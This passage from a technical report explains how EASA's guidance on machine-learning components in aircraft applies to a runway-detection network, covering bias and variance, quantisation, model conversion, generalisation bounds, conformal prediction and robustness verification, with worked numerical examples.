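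EASA does not list the number of abandoned training attempts among the LM-05 records, but an applicant would be wise to record it because a reviewer needs it to judge how much the final result depended on luck.

### Estimating bias and variance

Under LM-07-SL, the applicant has to balance bias and variance when choosing a model family, and to provide evidence that training is reproducible. A model has high bias if it is too simple for the task, so that it makes similar errors whatever examples it is trained on. It has high variance if its outputs depend heavily on which examples it was trained on. EASA suggests several ways to estimate bias and variance, including k-fold sampling, bootstrapping and the jack-knife.

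In k-fold sampling, the developer sets the test set aside and divides the remaining images into k folds. The developer trains the model k times, each time leaving out one fold and measuring the error on it. Suppose each of five folds contains images from different airports, and the developer tries three networks. The table gives the average error in pixels on the left-out fold. The variance is the average squared distance of the five results from their mean.

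| Fold left out | Small network | Large network | Large network with regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean | 6.0 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 1.30 | 0.07 |

The large network has the lowest mean error, but its error ranges from 3 to 6 pixels. Regularisation, which typically penalises large weights, makes it harder for a network to fit individual images. The third network, which is regularised, has a slightly higher mean error but much lower variance, so it is probably the best choice. If the requirement allowed an average error of 7 pixels, the small network would also be acceptable. EASA accepts a simpler model with higher bias if it meets the performance metrics, because simpler models are usually easier to train and explain, and may generalise better.

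These variances are rough estimates. Fold 4 was the hardest for all three networks, so part of the spread comes from the airports. But any two of the five training sets share three-quarters of their images, which makes the networks more alike than if each had learned from new data.

The bootstrap can separate bias from variance more clearly. The developer draws images at random from the training set, putting each one back, until the new set is as large as the original. Some images appear more than once and about 37% do not appear at all. The developer makes several such sets, trains a network on each and runs every network on the same new image.

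Suppose the runway threshold is at pixel row 405, and five networks place it at rows 410, 414, 409, 417 and 415. Their mean is 413, so the estimated bias is 8 pixels. Their squared distances from that mean are 9, 1, 16, 16 and 4, which gives a variance of 9.2. The two add up to the average squared error:

average squared error = bias² + variance = 64 + 9.2 = 73.2

Most of the error on this image is bias. More training images of the same kind would do little to reduce it, so the developer should consider a more flexible model. In practice, the developer would repeat the calculation over many images.

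The jack-knife leaves out one item at a time. With 10,000 images, this would take 10,000 training runs, so it suits small models. A developer could reduce the number of runs by leaving out one airport at a time instead.

The applicant then has to show that the chosen model's bias and variance meet the requirements (LM-08). EASA defines bias as the mean error on the training data (the in-sample error) and variance as the statistical variance of that error. These definitions are unusual and can mislead. A network that had memorised every training image would have no in-sample error, so both numbers would be zero even if different training images would have produced a very different network. The resampling results from LM-07-SL are better evidence. EASA also has the applicant look for systematic errors on the training set, which is more useful than these two numbers. For example, the runway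 network might always place the runway too far left at dusk.

### Repeating the training

Random choices also affect the result. Training software generates the initial weights, and usually the order of the images, from a starting number called a seed. Under LM-11, the applicant analyses how stable the learning algorithm is under changes such as replacing some training data, adding noise or labelling errors, starting from different weights, and using a different optimisation method or different hyperparameters.

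Suppose a developer trains the runway network with ten seeds. Nine of the networks have an average error between 4.6 and 4.9 pixels, and the tenth has an error of 7.8. The tenth result matters even though only one network will fly and it can be one of the nine. The developer may have to retrain later, for example after finding the survey aircraft with the slow clock, and needs to know that the process will produce a similar network again. The spread also helps a reviewer interpret the chosen network's score. If the ten errors were spread evenly from 4 to 8 pixels, the best score would probably be partly due to luck on the validation set.

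Reproducing the training can mean getting similar performance again or getting exactly the same weights. In LM-07-SL, EASA links reproducibility to low variance, which suggests the first meaning. Exact reproduction is more difficult, even with the same seed, because computers round numbers. The order in which they add numbers can therefore change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds each total back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, but a chip that adds thousands of products in parallel may add them in a different order on each run. The tiny differences can grow over millions of training steps.

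### Configuration management and quality assurance

EASA's configuration management objective (CM-01) covers version numbers, change control, archiving, baselines, reproducibility, problem reports and retention periods. A baseline is an approved set of items that people can change only through a formal process. The baseline for the runway network might contain its weights, the three data sets, the training and data-processing scripts, the seed, the library versions and the type of chip that ran the scripts.

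Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers and auditors should be able to trace each version of a model back to its training run and the original data. Suppose pilots report that the camera misplaces runways covered in frost. With the training records, engineers can check whether the training set included frosty runways, whether annotators labelled them correctly and whether an earlier version had the same fault. An applicant who starts from someone else's ready-made model may not have these records.

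In quality assurance (QA-01), people with the required degree of independence from the developers confirm that the team completed each planned activity or dealt with any deviation. If the plan called for ten seeds and the team tried only six, a quality engineer should find the discrepancy and ask for the missing runs or a justification. The engineer doesn't need to judge how good the network is, because verification covers that.

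### Shrinking the model

Aircraft computers often have less memory and computing power than training machines. Cima and colleagues estimate that a network that detects objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second may have about 100 million weights and need about ten trillion operations a second. At four bytes each, the weights alone would take up 400 megabytes.

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little. Quantisation stores the numbers with less precision, often as 8-bit integers, which would reduce the 400 megabytes to 100. Suppose all the weights lie between −1 and 1, and a developer represents them by whole numbers from −127 to 127. A weight of 0.137 becomes 17, because 0.137 × 127 is about 17.4. The 17 then stands for 17/127, or about 0.134. The rounding error of 0.003 is small, but every weight has a rounding error, and the network adds up many thousands of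 them.

Under LM-06, the applicant documents any optimisation after training that may affect the model's behaviour, and assesses its effect. Cima and colleagues call optimisation after training "delicate" because it could change the model's behaviour significantly. They note that most methods reduce accuracy less, for the same gain in speed, if the developer applies them during training or trains the network further afterwards.

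An average can hide a large increase in error under rare conditions. Quantisation could raise the runway network's error from 6 to 16 pixels on the 1% of images taken in fog, while raising its average error only from 4.7 to 4.8 pixels. It would therefore be sensible to compare the network before and after quantisation under each condition in the ODD.

### Freezing and conversion

Before implementation, the applicant writes a description of the final model (LM-15) and sets requirements for the implementation (IMP-01). The description has a counterpart in the draft ARP6983/ED-324. The requirements cover matters such as memory, response time and how far the inference model's outputs may differ from the trained model's. The applicant validates the description and the requirements (IMP-02), and gives any derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the system and its safety assessment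 (IMP-03).

When developers freeze the weights, they also delete the gradients, which the training software used to adjust the weights, and switch some operations out of training mode. Dropout, for example, disables random neurons during training so that the network does not depend too much on any of them. If dropout stayed on, the network could give a different runway position each time it processed the same image.

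Next, developers convert the model to a format that the aircraft's software can run, often through a neutral format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). According to Cima and colleagues, this can go wrong if the training and aircraft environments implement the same operation differently, give the same setting a different meaning or default value, or encode the input data differently. For example, if the training images stored colours in the order red, green, blue and the aircraft's software supplied them as blue, green, red, the network might still produce plausible but less accurate positions.

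The report adds that machine-learning practitioners will "unanimously confirm" that such problems occur even when a model only moves from one training framework to another. This suggests that the problem is common but doesn't show how large the differences are, so applicants have to measure them for their own models.

The applicant confirms that each transformation preserves the model's behaviour (IMP-04), identifies the tools and hardware involved, and validates any assumptions. Ideally, the model would give exactly the same output for every input before and after transformation, but differences in rounding make this difficult. Cima and colleagues suggest converting the model back to its original format, if the tools allow it, and comparing the result with the original. A match would be good evidence that the conversion preserved the model's description, but it would not prove that the aircraft's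 computer executes that description in the same way.

Some optimisations belong to this stage because they should not change the model's behaviour. One example from EASA is Winograd algorithms, which rearrange a convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across an image. Applying a 3 × 3 grid at four neighbouring positions normally takes 36 multiplications, but a Winograd algorithm can do it in 16. The result is the same apart from rounding.

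EASA's other example is the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers, which keep a set number of digits after the point. This is harder to distinguish from quantisation, which comes under LM-06. In effect, the applicant can treat the change as implementation if the differences stay within the tolerance from IMP-01. Otherwise, the model goes back through the earlier verification. A wide tolerance would let an applicant avoid some of that work, so reviewers should ask the applicant to justify it.

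A tolerance on the raw outputs may not be enough either. Suppose the system reports a runway only when the network's confidence is at least 0.5. If the trained model gives 0.5003 and the inference model gives 0.4998, the outputs differ by only 0.0005, but the system would report a runway only with the trained model. The applicant should also count how often the final decision differs between the two models.

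### Checking the model on the aircraft's computer

Developers follow existing software guidance for the inference model (IMP-05), but that guidance may need additions for matters such as memory management. Code that complies with it can still differ from the trained model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers cannot verify whether the code matches the trained model at the level of individual software or hardware items, and have to assess this once the model is part of the larger system or software.

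Under IMP-06, the applicant lists the properties that the transformations should preserve, such as accuracy or resistance to small disturbances, and verifies that they do. EASA expects this to require specific methods, such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof. For example, engineers might prove that the two models' outputs differ by no more than the tolerance for every input in a given range. But EASA says elsewhere that formal methods for robustness seem limited for now to local evaluations, which would mean small regions around particular inputs. For a large image network, applicants will probably need to combine proofs, tests and analysis of the implementation.

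The applicant also analyses how the training platform differs from the one used to verify the inference model, including differences in their mathematical libraries (IMP-07). This analysis is unnecessary if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the aircraft's computer. At six images a second, running 100,000 test images takes less than five hours, but running 1,000 slightly disturbed versions of each image would take more than six months. An applicant might therefore run the ordinary test set on the aircraft's computer and most of the disturbed images on faster machines, using the IMP-07 analysis to justify this.

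The applicant reports the inference model's performance on the test set to the safety assessment and explains any difference from the trained model's result (IMP-08). The applicant also repeats the checks for stability (IMP-09) and robustness (IMP-10), including edge and corner cases.

### Timing and graphics processors

The network also has to produce its answer in time. Worst-case execution time is the longest a program can take on a given computer. At six images a second, the runway network has 167 milliseconds for each image. If it usually takes 120 milliseconds but occasionally takes 190, it will sometimes miss the deadline even though its average time is well under the limit.

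The running time of a simple neural network is easier to predict than that of a conventional program, because the network performs the same arithmetic for every image, whereas the program may take different branches. But the time to fetch the network's weights can vary if other tasks are using the same memory. Cima and colleagues warn that a recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, may be unsuitable for a strict time limit if its number of outputs varies.

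Graphics processors have enough computing power, but applicants can't easily show how they behave. These chips often contain thousands of small processing units that share memory under a complex scheduler, and manufacturers largely treat the details as trade secrets. Nvidia, for example, documents an intermediate instruction set, but proprietary software translates it into the instructions the chip runs. An applicant therefore can't fully inspect the final program or calculate its worst-case running time with confidence.

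Each alternative has drawbacks. Cima and colleagues found that ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow for image networks but suitable for processing the networks' outputs. The finding is from a project that ended in 2021, and processors have improved since. Engineers can also use a programmable logic chip (an FPGA) or design a custom chip (an ASIC). Existing guidance covers both. These chips give engineers more control over memory and timing, but they must develop and verify the chip's logic, and probably also an instruction set and a compiler that translates the network into those instructions.

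### Upgrades after approval

Training software and aircraft computers will both change during an aircraft's life. As Bezzecchi and colleagues note, an earlier approval does not automatically carry over to a new platform. EASA sets out which objectives the applicant has to address again and where existing evidence will do:

| Objectives | New version of the training framework | New aircraft computer |
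|---|---|---|
| Collecting and preparing data (DM-01 to DM-07) | Existing evidence | Existing evidence |
| Training and verifying the model (LM-01 to LM-15) | Address again | Existing evidence |
| Implementing the model (IMP-01 to IMP-11) | Address again | Address again |
| Final completeness checks (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12) | Address again | Address again |

A new training framework therefore reopens more objectives than a new computer, which makes sense because retraining in the new framework can produce different weights. This also gives applicants a reason to keep old training software running for years. The last column may be too optimistic in some cases. If the new computer works only with 8-bit integers and the old one did not, the applicant has to quantise the model, and LM-06 applies again.

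## Evidence that performance will carry over to unseen data

In service, the runway network will process images from approaches flown after its training. The applicant therefore has to estimate how the network's error in service will compare with its error in development. Issue 02 has three objectives for this. Before training, the applicant states numerical limits on the difference between the two errors, called generalisation bounds (LM-04). After training, the applicant measures performance on the test set (LM-09) and uses the same set to verify the bounds (LM-14).

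### The generalisation gap

EASA compares two errors. The in-sample error, E_in, is the model's error on the training data. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is its expected error in operation. The generalisation gap G is the size of the difference:

G = |E_out − E_in|

Suppose the runway network fails whenever it places the runway more than 10 pixels from its true position. If it fails on 0.5% of the training images and would fail on 2% of images in service, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. The applicant can calculate E_in exactly but can never observe E_out, which is an average over every image the camera might take. A bound is therefore a statement of probability:

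P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the risk that the claim is wrong. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the applicant claims a probability of more than 99% that the gap is below 2 percentage points. The 99% refers to chance in which data were collected, not to the share of images on which the network works. If many teams each collected a dataset of the same size in the same way and trained a network on it, fewer than one team in a hundred would end up with a gap of 2 points or more.

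A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that fails on half of all images in both training and service has a gap of zero, so the applicant also needs LM-09. The applicant reports the test results for the safety assessment in the metrics it uses, and explains any difference between those metrics and those used in the bound. For example, a bound on errors above 10 pixels does not limit how often the network misses a runway altogether.

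EASA expects LM-04 and LM-14 to be harder to meet in unsupervised learning. Partly for this reason, it limits its guidance on unsupervised learning to constituents with items at IDAL D, or the equivalent levels for air traffic systems.

### Bounds based on the complexity of the model

For LM-04, EASA points applicants to statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well results on a sample carry over to new data. In 1971, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis related the gap between results on the sample and results on new data to the complexity of the model family. For a neural network, the model family is all the versions that training could produce by choosing different weights.

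Their measure of complexity is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, models that separate points on a page with a straight line can divide three points in all eight possible ways, as long as the points do not lie on one line, but cannot divide any set of four points in all sixteen. The VC dimension of this family is therefore 3. A family with a high VC dimension can fit almost any training data, including accidental patterns, so a low training error is weaker evidence that the model has learned something general.

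For n training examples, Issue 02 prints this bound:

G < √( [d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)] / n )

A common textbook version, from Vapnik, has two extra constants:

E_out − E_in < √( [d · (log(2n/d) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / n )

Both versions use natural logarithms and apply to errors that either happen or don't. EASA's version gives slightly smaller numbers, so an applicant would be safer using one with a published proof. The table shows both versions for a VC dimension of one million and δ = 0.01.

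| Training images | Bound as EASA prints it | Textbook bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| 10 million | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.087 | 0.093 |
| 10 billion | 0.031 | 0.033 |

A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.30 does not limit it. Even with 100 million images, a network that never failed in training might fail on 23% of images in service.

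A million is also low for d. The VC dimension of a deep network is typically at least as large as its number of weights, and the image network in Cima and colleagues' estimate had about 100 million. Reducing EASA's bound to 0.01 for such a network would take about 12 trillion training images, or about 65,000 years of images from a camera taking six a second.

The bound is weak because it has to hold for every network in the family and every possible distribution of images. The family includes networks that have memorised their training images and would fail on everything else. Training may well have found a much better network, but the formula does not depend on the particular weights it found. EASA acknowledges that for large models the bounds are often too large "without an unreasonable amount of training data", though it does not rule out applicants using sharper ones in the foreseeable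 future.

### PAC-Bayes and compression

PAC-Bayes bounds take account of what training did. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before using the training data, the developer chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. Training then leads to a second distribution, the posterior, concentrated on weights that work well. One common form of the bound is:

E_out < E_in + √( [KL + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n) )

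KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. With a million images, the second term is 0.05 if KL is 5,000 and 0.5 if KL is 500,000, however many weights the network has. So the bound is useful only if training produces a posterior close to the prior the developer guessed.

Both errors in this formula are averages over networks drawn at random from the posterior. The aircraft will carry one frozen network, which could be worse than the average, so the applicant would need a further argument to cover that network.

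Compression offers another way to reduce complexity, and EASA cites a 2018 paper on it. The idea is that a network with a short description can't have memorised much. If the developer can write the network in b bits, using a code chosen before training, then:

E_out < E_in + √( [b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / (2n) )

For the second term to be 0.05 with a million images, the whole network would have to fit in about 900 bytes. Even quantised to 8 bits, the 100-million-weight network takes up 100 megabytes. More refined compression bounds are tighter, but they have to start from the same very large numbers. The result applies only to the compressed network, so the applicant would have to fly that version or show that the original behaves the same way.

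The MLEAP Consortium tested generalisation bounds and found that some were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. The results depended on the architecture, so a conclusion about one method did not readily carry over to others. It also warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one of these to choose between networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse.

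These findings match the arithmetic above and don't favour any one side. Theory may well give a useful bound for a small network that processes a handful of numbers, such as a surrogate model for climb rates, but it currently doesn't for a deep image network.

### A bound from the test set

In the meantime, EASA suggests bounds that do not depend on the complexity of the model, which the applicant can obtain during testing. A simple one comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If E_test is the failure rate on n test images, then:

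P(|E_test − E_out| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test images and δ = 0.01, the margin of error ε is about 0.016. If the network fails on 1% of the test images, the applicant can claim with 99% confidence that it will fail on less than 2.6% of images in service. The number of weights does not affect ε because the developers fixed the network before using the test images. The calculation is the same as for an opinion poll, where the margin of error depends on the number of people polled.

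The cost is in data. Halving ε takes four times as many images, and none of them can help to train the network.

| ε (with δ = 0.01) | Test images needed | Labelling time at one minute per image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | 10,000 | about 170 hours |
| 0.005 | 106,000 | about 1,800 hours |
| 0.001 | 2.65 million | about 44,000 hours |

Labelling the images in the last row would take one annotator about 25 years. Increasing confidence requires far fewer extra images than increasing precision. With 10,000 images, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises ε only from 0.016 to 0.027.

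When failures are rare, an applicant can get a lower upper limit on the failure rate from the same data by calculating it from the binomial distribution. This calculation uses the observed failure rate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality allows for any rate. For 100 failures in 10,000 images, the upper limit drops from 2.6% to about 1.3%, which is still far above the failure rates that authorities require for the most critical functions.

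The choice of metric also matters, because the formula applies to quantities between 0 and 1. Suppose a single error can be as large as 4,000 pixels, roughly the width of a 12-megapixel image. An applicant who wants to limit the average error in pixels then has to multiply ε by 4,000. For 10,000 images, this gives a margin of about 65 pixels, which is useless for landing. It is better to limit how often the error exceeds 10 pixels.

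### Fitting the test bound to the objectives

EASA defines the gap as the difference between failure rates in service and on the training set, but the test bound covers only the difference between service and the test set. The applicant can bound EASA's gap by adding the observed difference between the test and training failure rates to the test bound. If the network fails on 0.5% of training images and 1.5% of 10,000 test images, the observed difference is 1.0 percentage point and the test bound is 1.6 points, so the gap is at most 2.6 points, with 99% confidence.

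The order of the objectives causes a further difficulty. LM-04 applies during planning, before training, when there are no test results. The applicant can still commit to a margin then, because ε depends only on n and δ. But under LM-14 the applicant has to verify the bound with the same test set that produced it, which is not an independent check. A second test set would provide one, but would double the labelling cost. Without it, the useful work under LM-14 is to show that the conditions behind the formula hold, for example that the developers did not adjust the network after seeing its test results. This is harder to ensure if software searches through many versions automatically.

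Verification is more informative when the bound comes from theory. Suppose an applicant predicts that the failure rate in service will exceed the rate on training images by less than 2 percentage points. The network then fails on 1% of training images and 5% of 10,000 test images. Allowing 1.6 points for chance, the failure rate in service is at least 3.4%, so the gap is at least 2.4 points and the prediction was almost certainly wrong. The applicant should look for a cause, such as training images that do not resemble the test images. The same results would easily have satisfied a predicted limit of 23 points. Passing LM-14 with a very loose bound is poor evidence that performance will carry over, because such a bound is almost impossible to fail.

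### Correlated images

The test bound holds only if the test images are independent samples from the operating conditions. Keeping the test set separate from the other sets does not ensure independence, because the test images can still be closely related to one another.

Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 100 approaches, with 100 images from each. If mud on the lens spoils one image, it probably spoils the rest of that approach too. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ between images from the same approach, and estimate the equivalent number of independent images as:

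n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of images per approach.

| Correlation within an approach | Equivalent independent images | ε (with δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.163 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the margin. Putting n_eff into the formula gives only an approximate margin. To keep the guarantee, the applicant can treat each approach as one sample with its own failure rate, which gives the value in the last row. Approaches to the same runway are also related because they share its markings and surroundings. If the 100 approaches went to only five airports, they would provide little evidence about performance at a sixth.

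Once an applicant has many images from one approach, paying to fly another at a new airport adds much more evidence than saving extra frames from the first. Reviewers should therefore ask how many flights, aircraft and airports a test set covers, as well as how many images it contains.

### Changes in operating conditions

The other assumption is that the images seen in service will resemble the test set. Suppose a network fails on 1% of daytime images and 8% of images taken at dusk. If 10% of the test images are from dusk, its overall failure rate is 1.7%, and a test of 10,000 independent images gives an upper limit of 3.3% on that rate. If an airline then uses the system mainly at northern airports in winter, where 40% of landings take place at dusk, the failure rate rises to 3.8%, which is above the limit even though the network and camera are the same.

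If the applicant knows the new mix of conditions, they can easily adjust for it by weighting the day and dusk results to match and recalculating the margin. It is harder to adjust for changes the applicant has not listed. For example, airports may replace their old runway lights with LEDs, or the manufacturer may change the coating on the lens.

If the probability of every possible set of images differs by no more than τ between testing and service, the failure rate can't rise by more than τ. But the change in the share of dusk landings alone makes τ at least 0.3, so this limit would allow a rise of at least 30 percentage points. Nobody can measure τ directly for images. The MLEAP Consortium notes that estimating completeness or representativeness objectively requires knowing the exact extent and distributions of what the data describe.

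### Averages that hide a bad region

A bound on the average failure rate can be correct even when the network is dangerous in part of its ODD. Suppose the runway network fails on 60% of images with a low sun over a wet runway, which make up 1% of landings, and on 0.4% of all other images. Its overall failure rate is about 1%. With 10,000 independent images, the applicant can show that the rate in service is below 2.6% and so meets a requirement of 3%. But a pilot landing into a low sun on a wet runway would get a wrong position most of the time. These errors would be too frequent for a flight computer to smooth over, though it might smooth over one bad image in a hundred.

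The applicant can instead calculate a bound for each region of the ODD. If there are 50 regions and the applicant wants a margin of 0.016 in each, with 99% confidence that all 50 bounds hold at once, each region needs about 17,400 independent images, or 870,000 in total. If the applicant sampled landings at random instead of by region, it would need about 1.7 million images to get enough of a condition that occurs in 1% of landings. Like coverage of the ODD, this method works only for the listed parameters. Failures caused by canals, for example, would be spread across several regions and might not stand out in any.

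For its project on detecting damage to aircraft, the MLEAP Consortium aimed for 95% accuracy and stressed that developers also need to know how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed. An inspector who knows that the system misses shallow dents can look for them. If the misses seem random, the inspector has to check everything again, which removes much of the benefit.

### Conformal prediction

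The consortium says that bounds rest on assumptions about data quality, so they need support from other analyses. It recommends statistical hypothesis tests, simulation under different scenarios, and conformal prediction, which attaches a margin to each model output.

To use conformal prediction on the runway network, the developer takes a separate calibration set of, say, 999 labelled images and ranks the network's errors on them from smallest to largest. For 99% coverage, the margin is the 990th smallest error, because (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. If this error is 12 pixels, the system reports every runway position with a margin of plus or minus 12 pixels. The true position in a new image will then lie within the margin with at least 99% probability.

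Such a margin may be more useful to engineers than a generalisation bound, because the flight computer can take it into account when it uses a position. The method also works with any network and needs relatively little data. But the calibration images and the new image must come from the same conditions, an assumption only slightly weaker than independent sampling, so changes in service and correlated images cause the same problems as before. The 99% is also an average over all conditions and over the choice of calibration images. The true position might fall within the margin on 99.5% of clear days but only 70% of foggy ones. Developers can calibrate separately for fog if they have enough images of it and the system can detect it.

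Conformal prediction does not limit the difference between a model's performance in training and in service, so it does not provide the bound that LM-04 requires. An applicant would have to present it as supporting evidence.

### Checking every input

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses exhaustive testing instead of statistics. It studies VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system from Stefani and colleagues' coverage study, and HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. For each system, a large table already holds the correct advice for every point on a grid of situations. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the tables in less memory, then ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever a network was wrong.

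In operation, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored correction for that point if there is one, and the network's answer otherwise. The combination therefore matches the original table at every grid point, regardless of the networks' accuracy.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
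| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, which they consider a stronger claim than a statistical bound. This is correct for the grid, because the developers have checked every input on it and no unseen data remain. The claim is easy to test because they have published the networks, the tables and the code.

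Real flight situations can fall between the grid points, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee does not extend to them. Two situations that round to the same point get the same advice, even if one needs a different response. The original table-based systems interpolate between points instead. An earlier, 2021 version of the method used formal verification to cover whole boxes of situations, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft are closest. The guarantee also depends on the table being correct, because the system will reproduce any mistake in it.

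The method is hard to extend to larger systems. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full operating range of the real drone system, ACAS Xu, would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each part of the system, compared with 53,792 in their version. The method would not work for a camera, because even a 10 × 10 image of black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions, and no table lists the correct answers for them.

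### Can applicants meet LM-04?

EASA and the German researchers agree that bounds from learning theory are usually too loose for large networks, but they disagree about what to do. EASA keeps the objective, accepts a bound based on test data for now and leaves room for better theory. Christensen and colleagues argue that no finite test set can show correct behaviour across a large input space, and that safety-critical systems should have built-in protection against wrong outputs. They developed the method they recommend, but their objection to testing holds without it. A test bound gives an upper limit on how often a model fails, but does not show which inputs will make it fail.

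EASA's position seems reasonable for functions that can tolerate occasional failures because a pilot or another system will catch them. Ten thousand independent samples are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, and collecting them forces the applicant to say where the data came from. That margin is far too wide for the most critical functions. For both kinds of function, a bound from the VC dimension of a deep network would meet the wording of LM-04, but a reviewer would learn almost nothing about safety from it.

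The proposed Issue 03 may make the distinction clearer. According to Christensen and colleagues, it splits LM-04 into S-LM-06, which applicants address in advance, and SU-LM-14, which they address afterwards and which also replaces LM-14. The MLEAP Consortium recommended a similar order, with developers estimating bounds before training and verifying them later. Christensen and colleagues say that their exhaustive check meets SU-LM-14, but that statistical bounds for large networks are still too loose to meet S-LM-06. If the final text keeps the split, the developer of an image network could use test results for SU-LM-14 but would still need other evidence for S-LM-06.

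## Robustness tests, explanations and monitoring in service

A test set gives the runway network's average failure rate, but unusual inputs can still make the network fail. EASA has the applicant search for such inputs before approval and study how the network produces its outputs. The system must also be able to detect problems in flight.

### Stability and robustness

Under LM-10, the applicant tests the trained model against its written requirements, including those for training and any for the whole constituent that engineers can check on the model alone. The applicant then analyses the test cases to confirm that they cover every requirement. For example, if the network must report no runway when none is in view, the applicant needs images without runways, which a data set from landing approaches may lack.

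A stable model gives nearly the same output when its input changes slightly in ways the applicant expects in service, such as from sensor noise (LM-12). To test stability, the applicant chooses a disturbance and a tolerance. For the runway camera, the disturbance might be a change of up to 3% in each pixel's brightness, and the tolerance a shift of 2 pixels in the reported position. The applicant disturbs images from the whole ODD, including edge cases, corner cases and singular points. At a singular point, a quantity jumps or has no defined value, as when a compass heading goes from 359 degrees to 0.

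Setting a tolerance is harder when a model chooses between actions. A collision-avoidance network that can advise a climb or a descent must switch between them somewhere, and near that point a tiny change in altitude will reverse the advice. The applicant can't require the advice to stay the same there, but can require both maneuvers to be safe.

Robustness tests cover adverse conditions (LM-13). Some test cases come from difficult parts of the ODD, such as snow or fog. Others are out of distribution, meaning they differ from the data the model was designed for, like an image taken through a cracked lens. The right response to such an image may be a warning instead of a runway position. EASA also asks for adversarial cases, which do not come from any requirement but may still disrupt the model's behaviour. An optimisation program can find them by searching, as an attacker would, for small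 changes to the input that increase the error.

Testing with random noise is a poor substitute for this search. If the component passes on 1,000 random disturbances of an image, the applicant can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 0.3% of such disturbances. But a 12-megapixel image can change in so many ways that even a far lower failure rate would leave many failures that an optimisation program could find. EASA suggests adding the adversarial cases to the collected data and retraining. The applicant should then repeat the search, because the new weights may have new weaknesses.

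ISO/IEC standards on AI, however, tend to call both properties robustness, according to the MLEAP Consortium. A supplier who reports a "robust" model may therefore have tested only small disturbances.

Under LM-16, verification is complete once its procedures, results and coverage have passed the final checks. The coverage checks include pairwise coverage of the ODD for performance and full coverage for stability. EASA lists no coverage measure for robustness, perhaps because there is no limit to what could happen outside the ODD. Applicants and reviewers therefore have to judge how many adverse cases are enough.

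### How to prove a property

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while formal verification covers every input in a region. Engineers specify the region and the acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes this as a formula. Around an input X, the region Ω contains every input Z within, for example, 5% of X. Each output fᵢ has a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. The largest violation at Z is:

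g(Z) = maxᵢ max( fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ, lᵢ − fᵢ(Z) )

The property holds if g(Z) ≤ 0 for every Z in Ω.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons. Each neuron replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

y = h₁ + h₂

When x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the output y is 1. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1, and the output must stay between 0.75 and 1.25.

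The simplest method, interval bounds, calculates the range of each quantity in turn:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| x₂ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| h₁ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| y | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The result is inconclusive. The highest value, 1.4, is above the limit of 1.25, but the network may still meet the requirement because no single input makes both neurons reach their highest values. h₁ reaches 1.2 only when x₂ is at its lowest, and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₂ is at its highest.

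A more precise method treats the two cases of the second ReLU separately. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 3, then h₂ is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Otherwise, y = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂ − 3) = 2x₁ − 3, which also lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The property therefore holds for every input in the region. With limits of 0.85 and 1.15, the analysis would have found a counterexample, since x₁ = 2.1 and x₂ = 0.9 give an output of 1.2.

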